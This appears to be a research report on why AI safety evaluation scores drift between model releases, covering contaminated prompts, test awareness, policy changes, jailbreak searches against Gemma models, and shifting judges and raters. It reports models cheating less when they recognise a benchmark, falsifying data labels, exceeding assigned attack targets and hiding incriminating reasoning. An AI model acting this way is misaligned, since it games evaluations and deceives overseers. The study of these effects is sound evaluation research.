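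The researchers estimated Rasch difficulties separately in each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages (63 problems for mathematics). They used these anchors to put each language on the English scale, then tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier than the anchors implied. They limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

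On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the tested knowledge questions showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. The share of knowledge questions with DIF ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The average shift across all items, flagged or not, was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in general knowledge. A shift of 1.14 would change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 76% or 24%, depending on its direction.

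The percentages exclude the anchors, which the researchers chose for their stability. In mathematics, 48.3% of the 187 tested problems had DIF. That is about 90 problems, or 36% of the full set if none of the anchors had DIF. The researchers also chose the anchors using the same responses they used for the test. If translation into Swahili had made every problem harder by the same amount, the anchors would have become harder too, and the analysis would have counted the change as lower ability in Swahili.

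Dhar and colleagues changed the wording of prompts and kept the models the same, whereas a comparison of successive releases keeps the wording and changes the models. A study of drift would need to estimate each prompt's difficulty separately in two pools of about 100 models, one older and one newer. It would also need anchors chosen for a reason other than their stability in the same data. Sealed prompts, like those in the random-groups design, are good candidates because developers cannot have trained on them. With sealed prompts as anchors, the evaluator need not assume that most published prompts have stayed the same.

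## Prompts that change their meaning after training

Tests for differential item functioning can show that a prompt's difficulty changed relative to other prompts, but not why. The newer models may have seen the prompt in training, or they may recognise it as a test, and an evaluator would have to respond differently in each case. To find the reason, the evaluator has to look at how a model gets from the prompt to the answer.

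The most useful way to define a prompt's meaning to a model is as the process by which the model gets from the prompt to its response. Suppose two versions both refuse to explain how to start a van that belongs to someone else. The older version refuses because it treats the prompt as a request for help with theft, while the newer one refuses because the prompt closely resembles one it was trained to refuse. Both versions receive the same prompt and the same score, but the newer one may still help with the same theft if the user describes it differently.

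Training is supposed to partly change how a model produces its answers. If a newer version refuses more requests because it gives more weight to harm, the developer wants to measure that change. A prompt keeps its meaning as long as the tendency to decline harmful requests produces the answer in both versions. If the change of version also affects the answer in some other way, the prompt's meaning has changed.

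### Response shift in patients

Health researchers have a similar problem with questionnaires. A patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After the extreme pain of renal colic, the patient rates the same back pain at 3. The back is no better, but the patient now has a different idea of the worst pain imaginable. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives this example in a review of 45 years of work on the effect.

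In 1976 the organisational researcher Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues distinguished three kinds of change in people's answers. *Alpha change* is real movement on a stable scale, *beta change* means the respondent has recalibrated the scale, and *gamma change* means the respondent now understands the concept differently. In 1999 the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, through recalibration, reprioritisation or reconceptualisation. The third column below shows where in a measurement model people usually look for each kind of change.

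| Change | In a patient | In the measurement model | Nearest counterpart in a new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha change | The pain eases and the rating falls | Trait level | A stronger tendency to decline harmful requests |
| Beta change, or recalibration | The worst pain imaginable is now worse | Intercepts or difficulties | A different threshold for what counts as harmful |
| Reprioritisation | After a car crash, relationships matter more to quality of life than physical functioning | Loadings or discriminations | More weight on being helpful, less on caution |
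| Gamma change, or reconceptualisation | After depression, the patient counts exhaustion as part of mental health | Which traits each item depends on | Answers that also depend on whether the prompt looks like a test |

Vanier and colleagues define response shift more formally. It occurs when the change in the construct does not fully explain the change in the scores:

ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables)

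Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are probability distributions, and the target change is the change in the construct. A shift in this sense is a failure of measurement invariance over time. Recalibration and the other two processes then explain how the shift happens but are not part of its definition. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* also discusses this difference. The formal definition suits AI evaluation better because it covers leaked prompts, which cause the same discrepancy but have no real equivalent among patients.

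The closest parallel is in psychiatry, where treatment can change how patients read questions about their symptoms. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* notes that treatment often includes education about the illness, which can affect how patients answer. Safety training may likewise change both a model's tendency to refuse and how it processes the prompts that measure this tendency.

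The analogy is weaker for recalibration. Vanier and colleagues assume that respondents are evaluating themselves, but a model that refuses a request is not rating itself. A patient's idea of the worst pain also interferes with what the researcher wants to measure, whereas a model's threshold for harm is a large part of what a refusal suite measures. Beta change in a model can therefore be hard to distinguish from the alpha change the developer hoped for.

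To detect recalibration, health researchers sometimes ask patients after treatment to rate how they were before it. This "then-test" depends on memory, but someone evaluating an AI model can rerun the older version instead.

### Prompts in the training data

Consider two requests for help with stealing a bicycle:

- "How do I steal a bike that has a U-lock on it?"
- "There's a nice bike outside the library with a U-lock on it. The owner's inside for an hour. What should I bring?"

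Suppose only the first of two prompts is in a published suite. A newer version might refuse that prompt and answer the second, even though the older version treated them alike.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways that test items get into training data. Web crawlers collect a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions. Fine-tuning datasets may contain similar questions, and some practitioners add test items to raise their models' scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, because paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data can still point to the right answer.

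The problem seems to be getting worse for capability tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which an AI agent stated hidden test requirements in 23% of its attempts, although nobody had given it those requirements. Its predecessor never did this. The newer agent also kept following the requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. In a separate experiment with four public base models and 20 benchmarks, some models wrote out complete test questions, with options and answers, that were not in their input.

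Scores can rise considerably when test prompts leak into training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on a clean set of similar size. Its score on one mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, but its score on another didn't change. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so a large gain is not by itself a sign of leakage.

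This evidence may not apply directly to safety prompts. Leaked exam questions often come with answers, but a list of harmful requests may not, so training on it won't necessarily teach a model to refuse. Refusals come from safety training, in which developers deliberately use harmful requests. This training makes a test suite unreliable only if the model learns to refuse requests that resemble the training examples but not others.

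*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment that shows this kind of gap, though between prompt formats rather than wordings. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only with chat prompts would have reported that the safety training worked.

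Leaks also affect some items more than others. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, and exposure makes an item worse at distinguishing between models. In a safety suite, the easy items are crude requests that nearly every recent model already refuses. Leaking them would barely change the total score, while leaking a jailbreak could change it much more.

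*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which marks every leaked example wrong but still counts it in the total. Suppose 40 of the 400 prompts in the running example leaked to the newer version, which responded safely to all of them. Its score would drop from 92% to 82%, below the older version's 85%. That is too harsh for comparing versions, because the newer one would probably have refused many of the 40 anyway. Dropping the 40 prompts for both versions is fairer. If the older version responded safely to 30 of them, the scores on the remaining 360 are 86% for the older version and 91% for the newer one, and the improvement shrinks from 7 points to 5.

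Both corrections require knowing which prompts leaked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 55-study review which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of leak, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

### Prompts that look like tests

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes giving two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. One prompt contained only the task, and the other added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" before the task.

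| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. If prompts that look like tests have the same effect as the line, a suite of such prompts would show twice the improvement that users get. The result comes from a few days' work on one deliberately chosen environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

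Developers and outside evaluators have more data on how often models recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures for Anthropic's models that come partly from tools for reading a model's internal activity. A judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. OpenAI instead searched its models' written reasoning on past coding tasks from its own staff. The evaluation company Apollo Research, whose results are in the GPT-6 Astra card, also used written reasoning but tested the models in scenarios designed to provoke deception and sabotage.

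| Measure | Earlier models | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal readings | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |
| OpenAI, reasoning on past coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Apollo Research, reasoning in scenarios | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |

The rows measure different things, but the rate rises in each. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. The trend is less clear for *metagaming*, OpenAI's broader category for reasoning about oversight and feedback outside the scenario. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put this kind of reasoning in writing more often than GPT-5.5 did, but Astra did so more often than Sol on some evaluations and less often on others.

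OpenAI recommends treating evaluations with a lot of metagaming much like contaminated ones. Evaluators have already discounted some results for this reason. Anthropic says it withheld full results on three families of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

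A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Anthropic asks for this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have: "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". A model that always did so would give valid scores however many tests it recognised. How much recognition changes a model's behaviour therefore matters more than how often the model recognises a test, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size of that change for Mythos 5.2.

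The evidence on that effect is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals for test awareness and related concepts in one of its models, the model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little (summarised by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*). Kaplan, however, cites work which found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. OpenAI's check also found little effect. Astra received 53% fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour on the coding tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model mentioned a test.

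Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that in simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment and often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. Evaluators therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes a newer model look safer than it is.

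### A different idea of the right answer

A developer can also change what it wants the model to do. Take these two questions:

- "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?"
- "Which household cleaners could I mix to make my flatmate ill?"

A model trained to refuse harmful requests should answer the first question and refuse the second. In 2025 OpenAI moved from this approach to *safe completions*, which requires the answer to stay within policy but lets the model help with any harmless part of the request. A newer version might respond to the second question by warning that the fumes can kill and suggesting ways to deal with the flatmate. A scoring rule that counts refusals would mark this answer as unsafe, while one that looks for harmful content would mark it as safe.

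When a policy change leads a newer model to refuse fewer prompts, the refusal rate has really fallen, and a suite that measures strictness should show that. The fall is not by itself a loss of safety, but a developer could also cite a policy change to excuse a real decline. Reporting the refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers separately lets readers distinguish the two cases.

Policies also change for particular subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model's safeguards target the same exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. A prompt asking for a vulnerability search may therefore get a refusal from Fable 5 and an answer from Fable 5.1, as Anthropic intended. An item written for the older policy would count the new answer as a failure.

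Some prompts no longer have one right answer even within a single release, because the answer depends on the user. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits for users known or predicted to be under 18, and to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. A prompt without that context tests only the policy for an ordinary adult, so OpenAI could greatly improve Astra's answers to teenagers without changing the score on that prompt.

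### Requests that earlier versions could not follow

An older version may give a harmless answer because it did not understand the request. For example, it might refuse a harmful request in plain English but respond with nonsense to the same request in a language it can barely read. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) gives a similar explanation for Llama 3.1's unreliable answers to encoded requests.

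When an older version can't read the language of a prompt and answers with nonsense, the scoring rule determines whether that answer counts as safe. If only harmful content counts as unsafe, the nonsense counts as safe. A newer version that can read the language then has to refuse the prompt to match that score. If it complies, the score falls, even though its tendency to refuse may be no weaker. If every answer except a refusal counts as unsafe, the nonsense counts as unsafe, and the newer version may score higher simply because it reads the language better.

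Understanding more can also make a model safer. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, so a model has to connect several hints before it can respond safely. Astra did much better than its predecessor, but this may be because it understood the conversations better rather than because it was more inclined to decline. Most people would still call this an improvement in safety, but we can learn little from it about how the model handles requests whose harm is obvious.

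A more capable model may also find an acceptable answer that the prompt's author had not considered. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) describes a customer service test in which the expected answer was to refuse to change a basic economy airline ticket, because the airline does not allow such changes. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the ticket to a different cabin and then changed the flight, which the test counted as a failure. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped doing this when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change. The ambiguity in the original wording only mattered once a model was capable enough to find the second reading.

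### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with a search program that kept modifying harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. The program ran three times against each generation and kept the most successful attack of each type. A smaller language model judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and not a refusal. Mitra also gave each model 400 unmodified requests from HarmBench.

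| Result | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to unmodified requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Harmful answers to attacks developed against it | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| All non-refusals to those attacks | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 did worse than both its predecessor and its successor on every measure. Mitra acknowledges that the attack results cannot reach statistical significance with three runs per model. The 400 unmodified requests give better evidence. Gemma 3 gave about 45 harmful answers to them and Gemma 2 about 21, a difference that would arise by chance well under 1% of the time if the requests were independent. These requests are a fixed suite, and they clearly show the rise and fall that Mitra says static benchmarks would miss entirely.

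Attacks developed against one generation rarely worked on another. They produced harmful answers between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time, and Gemma 4 was the most resistant, at 1.4% to 2.8%. Attacks developed against the later generations also did badly on Gemma 1, a 2024 model that Google cannot have trained against attacks that did not exist yet. The low rates on Gemma 4 therefore don't by themselves show that Google fixed the weaknesses that the older attacks exploited. A search program keeps whatever wording happens to work on one particular model, so most of the attacks it finds will fail on any other.

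Rerunning old jailbreaks on a new release can make the model look safer than it is. Attacks developed against other generations succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, less often than the unmodified requests did, though the comparison is rough because the two sets have a different mix of subjects. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with jailbreaks developed against Gemma 2 would have seen a low failure rate on the weakest of the four models.

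The first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. Correcting this reduced the success rates by a factor of 2 to 3 on the model an attack was developed against, and by a factor of 6 to 16 on other generations. The failure rate on copyright attacks fell from 100% for every generation to between 16% and 34%. The four generations stayed in the same order, but Gemma 2's apparent safety lead over Gemma 1 shrank from 14 points to about 2, which is well within the noise.

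The new figures depend heavily on the judge. A larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts that Mitra rechecked. The overall rates also average over large differences between subjects. The success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, while misinformation attacks still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma 4.

Nobody outside Google can say why Gemma 3 did worse. It was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects this disrupted the safety training. Mitra also considers that the search program may find more harmful responses simply because the model is more capable. If Gemma 2 tried to help with a cybercrime request but produced something useless, and Gemma 3 produced something that worked, the harmful rate would rise even if both models were equally likely to refuse. But the non-refusal rate also rose, so greater capability is unlikely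 to be the whole explanation.

### Fresh prompts and new wordings

An evaluator can tell some of these causes apart by changing the prompts and checking whether the versions still score differently. The table shows what to expect if a single cause explains the whole difference.

| Cause | Fresh prompts of the same kind | Old prompts in new words | Old prompts with a test cue added |
|---|---|---|---|
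| Prompts in the training data | Difference disappears | Difference shrinks, unless close copies leaked too | Little effect |
| Test recognition | Difference remains if the fresh prompts look like tests | Difference remains | Difference may grow, unless the model had already recognised the test |
| New policy | Difference remains | Difference remains | Little effect |
| Better comprehension | Difference remains | Difference disappears if the new words are easy to read | Little effect |

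Fresh prompts are the best check for leaks. Suppose the scores rise from 85% to 92% on the old prompts and from 84% to 87% on 400 fresh ones. Four of the seven points gained on the old prompts then seem specific to those prompts. With one answer per prompt, however, the standard error of that 4-point gap is about 3.3 points, so the evaluator needs more prompts or several answers to each. Giving the fresh prompts to both versions, as in the single-group design, shows whether those prompts are harder than the old ones. Fresh prompts don't help detect the effect of a new policy, because it affects old and fresh prompts alike.

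Rewording existing prompts takes less work than writing new ones. Kaplan used 30 questions for each of two kinds of behaviour and worded each question in six ways. Answers to the six wordings tend to agree, so Kaplan treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. A model that passes a test with reworded prompts may still have seen the originals, because rewording does not always prevent a model from using what it memorised. Rewording can also change the request, and a politer or vaguer version may call for a different answer.

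An evaluator can learn more by changing a detail that reverses the right answer. The auditors who changed an agent's task to contradict the hidden requirements used this method. For the bicycle question, an evaluator could add that the user owns the bike, has lost the key and is standing next to it with the receipt. If the newer version still refuses and the older one helps, the newer one may be responding to the familiar sentence, or it may have become overcautious in general. To help tell which, the evaluator should make similar changes to fresh prompts and compare the results.

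### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show that a model has recognised a test or misread a request. It is the most direct evidence of how a model reached its answer that an outside evaluator is likely to get, but it is incomplete. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness, because a model can recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. Models that don't reason in writing mention being evaluated less than 1% of the time.

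The reasoning text also changes between releases. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of previous models, and reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its reasoning text. A lower rate of stated test awareness in the next release could therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often, so this check needs measurement invariance just as the prompt suite does.

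### Reading internal activity

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can look for test awareness in its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open models. They recorded each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity as a direction for classifying other prompts. At each model's best layer, a random real conversation scored as more like ordinary use than a random test prompt more than 70% of the time.

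These readings were almost unrelated to what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the correlation between the internal and written measures was below 0.19 in every model, about the same as for random directions. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluation" side, the model mentioned being tested more often, so the direction has some influence on the answers.

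Heidari and colleagues also compared training stages of two Olmo models, which is close to comparing releases. On the same prompts, the share of the larger model's answers with some sign of test awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. The internal direction changed noticeably between the base model and the first stage of fine-tuning (a cosine similarity of 0.83 in the larger model, where 1 means identical) but hardly changed afterward. A detector built for one version may therefore work on a lightly retrained successor, but an evaluator should rebuild it for a release with new pretraining.

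This kind of detector may also respond to style. The real conversations came from a collection of user chats, and the test prompts came from a benchmark about honesty. They differ in tone and format as well as purpose, so the detector might mistake a harmful request copied from a real user for ordinary use, or a formal request from a real user for a test.

A model's internal readings can change well before its answers do. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful content. In a Llama model, the internal readings and the answers changed together as the harmful share rose. In a Qwen model that reasons before it answers, the internal readings changed steadily, but until the harmful share reached 90%, the answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the Qwen model's answers changed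 steadily too.

A developer who tested the Qwen model only with reasoning on would have reported no change. That report would have been accurate for users who always leave reasoning on, but not for a business that turns it off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. The internal readings alone could not have shown which users would be affected.

### Adding and removing signs of a test

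Peralice's extra line is an easy way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on thinking that it is in a test. If adding the line has no effect, the model may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have already recognised the test without the line. The same wording may also work better on some models than on others, because *EvalDetectBench* found that prompts for eliciting test awareness don't transfer well between model families.

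Removing the signs of a test is harder and more useful. For the coding comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models produce that turn with simulated tools. A judge shown the original and Astra's simulated version side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the reasoning in the original traffic. Some of that gap may come from Astra itself, since several models produced the original traffic, but the simulation probably still contains signs that a capable model can notice.

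## Changes in judges, raters and test conditions

A safety score can also change even when the prompts and the model stay the same. A new judge may make different mistakes from the old one, or the evaluator may have changed the system prompt, the length limit or the service that runs the model.

### How a judge's errors enter the score

Suppose two versions both give unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts, and the developer switches judges between them. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe answers it marks as unsafe, and its *specificity* is the share of safe answers it marks as safe. The old judge scores 0.95 on both. The new judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, so it misses more unsafe answers but raises fewer false alarms.

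If u is the true unsafe rate, the reported rate is

r = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

If 10% of each version's answers are unsafe, an old judge that flags 95% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones gives an unsafe rate of 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%. A new judge that flags 80% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones gives 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 9.8%. The reported unsafe rate falls by 4.2 points although neither version is safer. Fewer false alarms account for 2.7 of those points, and additional missed unsafe answers account for the other 1.5.

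An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for u:

u = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The old judge's figures (0.09 / 0.90) and the new judge's (0.078 / 0.78) both give 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for language-model judges and estimating their error rates from answers that people have labelled.

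These estimates add noise to the corrected rate. A random sample of 200 labelled answers would contain only about 20 unsafe ones, so the estimate of the new judge's sensitivity would have a standard error of about 0.09. For a suite of 400 prompts, the corrected rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected rate of 9.8%.

Keeping the same judge avoids the false improvement, but the reported change is still smaller than the true change. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the new judge, a true fall of 5 points would appear as a fall of 3.9 points.

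### Errors that depend on the style of the answer

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge does better than guessing. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the answers whose score needs correcting. If the labelled answers all come from the older version, measurement invariance must also hold for the judge, meaning that its errors depend only on whether an answer is safe, not on which version wrote it.

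Several experiments suggest that the assumption often fails. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested judges on harmful replies that were unchanged except for an added opening sentence, "I can't help with that". The addition flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude's. Suppose the old judge in the example reacts as GPT-4o-mini did, and a newer version of the tested model learns to open its harmful answers with this sentence. The judge's sensitivity drops from 0.95 to 0.76, and the reported rate falls from 14% to 12.1%, although the answers are just as harmful.

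Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as the style of the output could increase the share of harmful answers a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges validated on one model's answers do worse on those of other models, and many were close to random guessing on answers to adversarial prompts. Successive releases can also differ in style. For example, when OpenAI moved from refusals to safe completions, its judges had to assess many more partial answers.

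Correcting a score with the wrong error rates can make it less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

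The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its value of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any error. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method started from human labels for each model's own answers and used the judge only to refine the result. It put Gemma 15 points ahead, which is the right direction but three times the true gap.

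Safety judges may do better than this on clear refusals. But Fiedler also found a false difference in mathematics, where the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models. Their true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Successive releases are often nearly tied, so a shared correction could also create a false difference between them.

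### Linking judges through stored answers

A developer who has kept the older version's answers can have the new judge score them. This is the single-group design, with judges in place of test forms. Suppose the true unsafe rate falls from 10% to 5%, and both judges score both sets of answers.

| Answers from | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Newer version | 9.5% | 5.9% |

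A developer who compares the older version's published score with the newer version's score from the new judge sees a fall of 8.1 points. Within a column, where the judge stays the same, the fall is 4.5 or 3.9 points, a little below the true 5, as the formula predicts. Rescoring requires no new answers, so it still works after the developer has retired the old model and can no longer rerun it.

If one judge's scores fall between versions and the other's rise, at least one of them makes errors that depend on the version. People then have to label a random sample of each version's answers, preferably mixed together and with the version names hidden. Fiedler notes that a new judge can score the same labelled answers, so the developer can reuse the labels for later judges. People must still label answers from each new release, in case its style has changed.

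All of this requires the full text of the answers. Latif, Dailey and colleagues released 6,400 labels for the main results of *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), in records that omit the generated text. Others can recompute the unsafe rates from those records but cannot rescore the answers with another judge.

### New versions of the same judge

A provider can also change a judge by updating the model behind it, without the developer choosing a new one. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran two fixed judging prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The judges graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared the grades with human ones. Developers use safety judges in much the same way, although this study did not test safety.

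Newer versions of a judge model did not consistently match human grades more often. With a prompt that asks directly for a grade, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on 55.8% of the pairs in one collection, and GPT-5 Mini on only 35.6%. With a prompt that has the judge answer a list of questions first, GPT-4o Mini matched on 39.0% and GPT-5 Mini on 45.1%.

With the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the pairs that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The paper reports this loss as 28.0% of the correct grades, but the figure must be a share of all pairs, because losing 28% of the correct grades would lower the match by only about 16 points, and it fell by 20 to 22. Even updates that helped overall undid some correct grades. Smaller updates could be almost harmless, as between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, where the loss with the direct prompt was 2.3%.

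Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab also cite a case closer to safety, in which updates to a commercial toxicity-scoring service changed earlier results and even the ranking of the models. A developer can avoid this problem by running a judge from downloaded weights. If the judge is hosted, the developer can rescore a few hundred labelled answers before each comparison and check whether the verdicts have changed.

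### Two panels of human raters

Human raters can also differ between releases. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 adversarial prompts to four models that accept images, and later gave the same prompts to the models' successors. Twenty-six red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful answers) wrote the prompts. Half of the prompts were text only, and the rest included an image.

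A panel of 17 people rated the first four models' answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and a panel of 12 rated the successors' answers. The two panels produced 82,256 ratings without knowing which model had written each answer. The study counts any rating above 1 as a successful attack. The table gives shares of ratings, calculated from the counts in the appendix.

| Family | Versions | Harmful at all | Moderately harmful or worse | Flat refusals |
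|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4o to 5 | 19.2% to 26.6% | 15.2% to 12.7% | 62.8% to 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5 to 4.5 | 10.7% to 19.1% | 5.7% to 8.2% | 12.9% to 1.4% |
| Pixtral | 12B to Large | 62.4% to 54.9% | 53.4% to 43.4% | 2.1% to 0.8% |
| Qwen | VL Plus to Omni | 38.6% to 33.9% | 30.9% to 26.9% | 31.1% to 40.0% |

Some of the paper's figures conflict. Its summary reports that attack success across the GPT models rose by 8 points overall, rising 18 points for prompts with images and falling 4 for text alone. But the results section lists GPT-4o at 6.7% with images and 4.3% for text, and GPT-5 at 27.4% and 26.2%, which would mean rises of 21 and 22 points. The appendix lists GPT-4o at 9% with images and 30% for text, which matches the summary. The rating counts also support the appendix, since 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were above 1. The paper attributes Claude's low harm to high refusal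 rates, but by its own counts GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often than either Claude model.

Whether GPT became less safe depends on how harmful an answer must be to count as unsafe. "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while ratings of more serious harm fell. GPT-5 had almost stopped giving flat refusals, so the second panel had many more partial answers to grade. Most disagreements between raters were about adjacent grades, such as "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. A somewhat stricter panel could therefore have raised GPT-5's attack success rate considerably.

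The two panels apparently had no raters or answers in common. Each successor has 8,712 ratings, or 12 for each of the 726 prompts, while each earlier model has 11,852, so neither panel rated the other's models. One of the paper's statistical models includes 29 participants, the sum of the 17 and 12 raters on the two panels, which suggests that no one served on both. Without any overlap, the ratings can't distinguish a stricter second panel from more harmful successors.

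The study's statistical analysis partly allows for this by giving each rater a separate severity, with a standard deviation of 0.60 on the log-odds scale. If both panels came from the same pool of raters, their average severities would differ by chance with a standard error of

0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) = 0.23

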